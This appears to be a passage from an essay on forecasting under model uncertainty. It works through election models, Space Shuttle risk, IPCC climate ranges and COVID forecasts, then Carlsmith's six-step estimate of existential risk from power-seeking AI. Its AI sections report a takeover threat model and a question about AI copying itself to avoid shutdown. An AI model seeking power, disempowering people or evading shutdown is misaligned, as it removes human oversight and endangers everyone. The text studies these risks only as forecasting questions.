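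The sceptics' belief about timing is a natural place to apply it. Suppose a sceptic shares the group's median forecast of a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, but grants a 5% chance that AI will displace humans as the main force in the world by then, centuries before she expects. Her forecast implies that, if this displacement happens, the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is at most 2.4%. She could reasonably believe this, since displacement might come late in the century or turn out well. But if she also sees a 30% chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, she needs to explain why so little of that harm would come early if displacement did, or why so little of it would be existential.

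This test doesn't work on a group's medians. Suppose one forecaster puts a 1% chance on being wrong and a 10% chance on extinction in that case, another gives 5% and 1%, and a third gives 20% and 50%. Their floors are 0.1%, 0.05% and 10%. Multiplying the median chance of being wrong, 5%, by the median risk in that case, 10%, gives a floor of 0.5%, but the median of the three floors is only 0.1%. All three forecasters can still be consistent. The test requires asking each forecaster for both probabilities as well as their overall estimate.

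The institute has asked for similar pairs of numbers in its projects. In the survey after the XPT, it asked for the risk if AGI arrives by 2070. In the adversarial collaboration, participants gave the probability of various events by 2030 and the risk of existential catastrophe if each one happened. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views about AI risk.

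These questions are about events in the world, such as whether evaluators will find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. They don't ask how likely a forecaster is to have misjudged the evidence she already has. They can still show how a forecast includes possible bad news. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 3.37%. If it doesn't happen, she will go down to 0.41%. Her forecast is already the average of the two:

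0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

Anyone who raised her 1% because the event *might* happen would be counting it twice.

Even the best of these questions explained little of the disagreement. One of the strongest, about dangerous abilities such as self-copying, would be expected to narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Another informative question for each group was whether its own members would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of surprising new information. A sceptic who answers this question comes close to stating both parts of the test: the chance that people whose reasoning she trusts will decide they were wrong, and the risk she would then believe in. Her answer would still omit any mistake that the whole group never notices.

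## Cases where explicit models and human judgment estimated the same event

Comparing a model's estimate of an event with human judges' estimates of the same event shows how far the judges departed from the model, and sometimes whether they were right to. The two are rarely independent, because judges often know the model's answer and modellers put their own judgments into their models.

### The 2016 presidential election

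Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton in the 2016 US presidential election. The final forecast from FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's website, had given him a 29% chance of winning. Four other statistical models had given him 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%, and betting markets had given him 18%.

The models used much the same polls but made different assumptions about polling errors. Averaging many polls removes most of the error if the polls' errors are independent. But in 2016, almost every swing-state poll erred in the same direction, overstating Clinton's support by two to six points (Quanta Magazine, 2016).

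*Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, gives FiveThirtyEight's election-morning estimates of Trump's chances as 21.1% in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the three results had been independent, he would have had a 0.8% chance of winning all three. But pollsters who miss certain voters in Wisconsin will probably miss similar voters in Michigan. If one error could tip all three states, his chance of winning them all could have been as high as 16.5%.

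*Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) adapted a model from epidemiology and found that a Trump victory became about four times as likely when errors were correlated among demographically similar states. An indexing error in an earlier version had matched states with the wrong demographics, the kind of mistake that the C in Ord and colleagues' formula is meant to cover.

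A poll's margin of error measures within-model uncertainty, while an error shared by all the polls is a form of across-model uncertainty. FiveThirtyEight estimated the second kind from the accuracy of polling averages since 1972. Its simulations included national errors as well as errors confined to a region or a group of voters. It also allowed for the 12% of voters who hadn't committed to either main candidate, compared with 3% in 2012. A model can therefore allow for errors in its own inputs, and anyone who raised the 29% because "the polls might be wrong" would have counted that doubt twice.

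Other forecasts seem to have left out most of the chance that the polls were wrong. The model on Votamatic, another forecaster's website, at one point gave Clinton a 96% chance of winning. Its author wrote afterwards that she could have lost only through a major campaign event or a major failure of the polls. The 96% therefore looks close to P(X|A), where X is a Clinton win and A is the polls being sound.

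The size of the allowance for shared error is itself a judgment. Nautilus' *The Devil in the Polling Data* showed that very small changes in the assumed shared error can greatly change a candidate's chances. It criticised FiveThirtyEight for stating Clinton's probability as 71.4% when the figure was so sensitive to that assumption.

It is hard to tell whether the bettors had allowed for errors in the models. Their 18% was higher than four of the five models' figures and higher than the average of all five, about 11%, as one would expect if they had. But they may instead have trusted FiveThirtyEight more than its rivals, and markets often overprice unlikely outcomes.

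Bettors had done worse a few months earlier, when Britain voted on whether to leave the European Union. The polls correctly showed that the outcome was uncertain, with Remain only about half a point ahead, but bettors judged Remain the heavy favourite. Leave won by about four points. FiveThirtyEight suggests that Londoners read the evidence selectively because leaving was unthinkable in their social circles.

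For the 2020 election, *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) compared *The Economist*'s statistical model with a prediction market. The two made different kinds of errors in individual states, and a simple average of them did better than either. This result supports Lindley and colleagues' suggestion of averaging a calculation with a judgment, but it comes from only one election.

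Trump's victory is some evidence for FiveThirtyEight's 29% forecast over the 2% forecast, though not proof that 29% was right, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The result was over 14 times as likely under the 29% forecast, so a reader who had trusted the two models equally should afterwards strongly prefer FiveThirtyEight's. But it was only 1.6 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the betting markets', which is little reason to prefer one to the other.

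Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to collect better evidence of forecasters' accuracy. A forecaster who calls three-quarters of elections correctly would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone tossing a coin. If the favourite's true chance is always 89%, a forecaster who says 89% would need 2,588 years to have the same chance of beating one who says 85%.

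A forecaster's errors in one election are correlated across states, much like the errors of people in a crowd, so state results provide less information than the same number of independent results. With a correlation of 0.2, 51 results from one election are worth fewer than five independent ones.

Berry (2024) disagrees in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, arguing that various statistical methods can evaluate forecasts in a reasonable time. How long it takes probably depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Nobody will soon be able to tell whether 89% or 85% was the better forecast, but two or three elections would be enough to discredit a model that kept giving the eventual winner a 2% chance.

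### The Space Shuttle

After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 launches, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts. Feynman pointed out that if the managers' figure were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

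The programme flew 135 times before it ended in 2011, and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the risk had been the managers' 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record therefore all but rules out the managers' figure, but it is compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 20 and 1 in 550 per flight.

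The managers' figure was closer to a target than to the output of a sound model, so this case is weaker evidence for judgment over models than it looks. The engineers' judgments fitted the evidence better. Feynman's appendix to the commission's report cites a count of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals that failed, had also warned six months before the launch that the seals could cause a catastrophe, and on the night before it they argued against launching.

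NASA later carried out formal risk assessments, which combined the failure rates of individual parts with the ways one failure could lead to another. A retrospective assessment near the end of the programme put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If that is right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low when they gave it. They were much better informed than the managers, but the later assessment could include dangers they hadn't recognised or had underrated, such as the falling insulating foam that led to the loss of *Columbia*. The retrospective figure for the early flights may be somewhat high, though, because the shuttle flew safely 24 times before *Challenger* was lost, and the chance of that was only 8% if the risk was 1 in 10 per flight.

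### Climate projections and model-land

Climate scientists have made an explicit discount for model error in official reports. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* describes three kinds of uncertainty in a climate model: structural uncertainty about which processes to represent and with what equations, parametric uncertainty about the numbers in those equations, and initial condition uncertainty about the state from which the simulation starts. Researchers study how much these matter by comparing the results of ensembles, which are sets of simulations with different equations, parameters or starting points.

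Some methods turn the spread of an ensemble directly into probabilities. If 90% of the simulations fall within a range, these methods give the real climate a 90% chance of falling within it. But the models are not independent samples of all the ways to represent the climate. Limited computing power forces every team to simplify small-scale processes such as cloud formation. Parker notes that a team may also add a process because it already has the code, or because a leading group has included it and others now expect it. These choices can leave many models with the same error, which the spread between them doesn't measure.

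In the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the middle 90% of model results under the highest of its main emissions scenarios ranged from 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The panel called this range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, because its experts judged that the models didn't cover all the uncertainty. They therefore allowed up to a 34% chance of a result outside the range, instead of the 10% implied by the spread of model results.

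The correction for unpriced error gives an idea of how large this discount is. Here q is the 90% chance that warming falls within the range, e is the chance that the models share a serious error, and r is the chance that warming falls within the range if they do. If r is zero, lowering 90% to 66% takes an e of about 27%. If r is 50%, it takes an e of 60%. These are the largest values of e compatible with the word "likely", which means a chance of at least 66%.

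Nobody can check this discount against the outcome until late in the century. It also widens the uncertainty in both directions, so it doesn't show whether the models' estimates are more likely to be too low or too high. For its 2021 report, the panel combined simulations with observed warming and other evidence, and gave "very likely" ranges for global temperature, meaning a probability of at least 90%. The independent evidence reduced the need for a discount, much as a second safety argument lowers the floor on the risk from a particle collider.

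Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith describe the general problem in *Escape from model-land* (2019). Model-land is their name for an imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are true, so its probabilities are correct. People who make decisions in the real world have to work out how far those probabilities hold there. Weather forecasters can do this by comparing many past forecasts with what happened. When a forecast concerns conditions that nobody has observed, experts have to judge how far the model is still a good guide, as they did in choosing the IPCC's "likely".

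Smith has also argued that scientists should publish a "probability of a big surprise" alongside their forecasts. This is the chance that the model's probabilities are seriously misleading because the model leaves out something important. In the notation for safety reports, it is roughly P(¬A). Readers could then apply the discount themselves without guessing whether the scientists already had. They would still need to estimate P(X|¬A), the probability of the event if there is a surprise.

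A decision-maker may not need to settle on one probability. In *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, Roussos (2020) has doubts about averaging the hurricane models that insurers use, and instead adapts a method called the confidence approach. It uses nested ranges of probabilities, where a wider range deserves more confidence, and the stakes determine how much confidence a decision requires. An insurer could use a narrow range for a small contract and a wide one for a risk that could bankrupt it.

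### COVID-19 forecasts

The pandemic allowed researchers to compare models and people on many outcomes within a few months. In a 2022 study, Nikos Bosse and colleagues compared human and model forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Germany and Poland, one to four weeks ahead. They pooled the human forecasts, which came from researchers and volunteers, and compared them with an ensemble of the models that teams had submitted to a public forecasting project.

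The study used the weighted interval score, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them, so lower scores are better. In forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd did better than the model ensemble on cases, with a score 0.89 times the ensemble's, but worse on deaths, with a score 1.26 times the ensemble's. One plausible reason is that deaths follow from infections that have already occurred, so they suit calculation, whereas cases depend more on how people and governments will behave.

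The crowd's intervals were too narrow even when it forecast cases, where its forecasts were close enough to the outcomes to beat the models. Outscoring a model is therefore not evidence that a crowd has fully allowed for its own errors, especially for outcomes far from its central forecast.

Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter (2021) tested the ranges people give for forecasts, without comparing them to a model. In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the pandemic by the end of the year. For each prediction, people gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8, and the public's contained fewer.

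The experts substantially underestimated how big the pandemic would become. Because all four questions depended on its size, the result is closer to one test than four. It is still a clear case of skilled people allowing too little for the chance that they were wrong about something new.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The explicit model of existential risk from AI is a chain of conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The AI systems in question make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

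Superforecasters then answered the same questions for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. Twenty-one of them worked alone in September 2022. They later debated the questions as a team, and other superforecasters joined them. Everyone could update their answers in May 2023. The table shows Carlsmith's probabilities and the superforecasters' medians.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
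|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
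| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **All six steps multiplied** | **5%** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall probability stated** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith's 5% comes from a model whose inputs are judgments, and he describes it as unstable. With low-end and high-end inputs, it ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, thought 5% was much too low.

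The 5% also contains some allowance for flawed reasoning. Carlsmith suspected that detailed visions of the future like his are generally wrong, and he knew that the people he discussed AI with most were unusually worried about it. He tried to include both doubts in his probabilities for the steps, though only "hazily".

Carlsmith lists three ways in which multiplying the probabilities of steps can go wrong. People may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier steps have happened, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also avoid very high probabilities, which lowers the product more as the number of steps grows. If six steps each deserve 95% but a forecaster says 85%, her product falls from 74% to 38%. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if one step is false. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong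 incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI if its inputs are right, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes outside the six steps.

As a check, he reduced the argument to three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to the six-step version. Using fewer steps, or none, can also mislead, because a single overall judgment can hide how many things have to happen together. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities can also inflate a product. If two steps each deserve 1% and a forecaster gives each 5% because she won't go lower, the product is 25 times too high.

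In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says the superforecasters' lower risk estimates changed his view only a little, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how far to defer to them on long-term questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. Still, he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

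Part of the disagreement is more about ethics than forecasting. Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that the permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters gave 40%. Using his figure for that step would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%.

In 2023 the superforecasters' overall probability, 1%, was nearly five times the product of their median probabilities for the six steps. They were asked for the probability that all six steps would happen, so the difference should not include an allowance for other routes to catastrophe. It doesn't necessarily reflect an allowance for flaws in the argument either, because the product of medians can differ from the median of individual products even if every forecaster is consistent. In the first round the stated median was lower than the product, at 0.3% against 0.9%.

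In Good Judgment's spreadsheet of individual answers from that first round, 13 of the 18 superforecasters who gave a usable overall probability reported the product of their own step probabilities, allowing for rounding. So for most of them, the overall number was not a separate holistic forecast that could check the calculation. Of the other five, four gave a number higher than their product and one gave a lower number, although one of the four had answered under two definitions and the spreadsheet averages those answers.

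Two of the gaps are very large. One superforecaster gave probabilities for the steps that multiply to about 0.4%, but gave an overall probability of 15%. Another gave probabilities that multiply to 0.007%, but an overall probability of 5%. The second person's first four steps already multiply to only 2.4%, so the chance of all six can't be 5%. At least one of the answers must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which.

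The product could be less accurate than the direct estimate, because this person may have given the last three steps their probabilities as of today (7%, 5% and 6%) without assuming that the earlier steps had happened. Alternatively, 5% may have been a loose way of saying "unlikely", chosen without considering how much would have to go wrong. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying gave a different answer from a direct estimate, and in which direction. A more specific follow-up would ask this person to suppose that power-seeking AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, and to re-estimate the chance of human disempowerment. If the answer rose well above 5%, the product was too low, and if it stayed at 5%, the overall estimate would have to come down.
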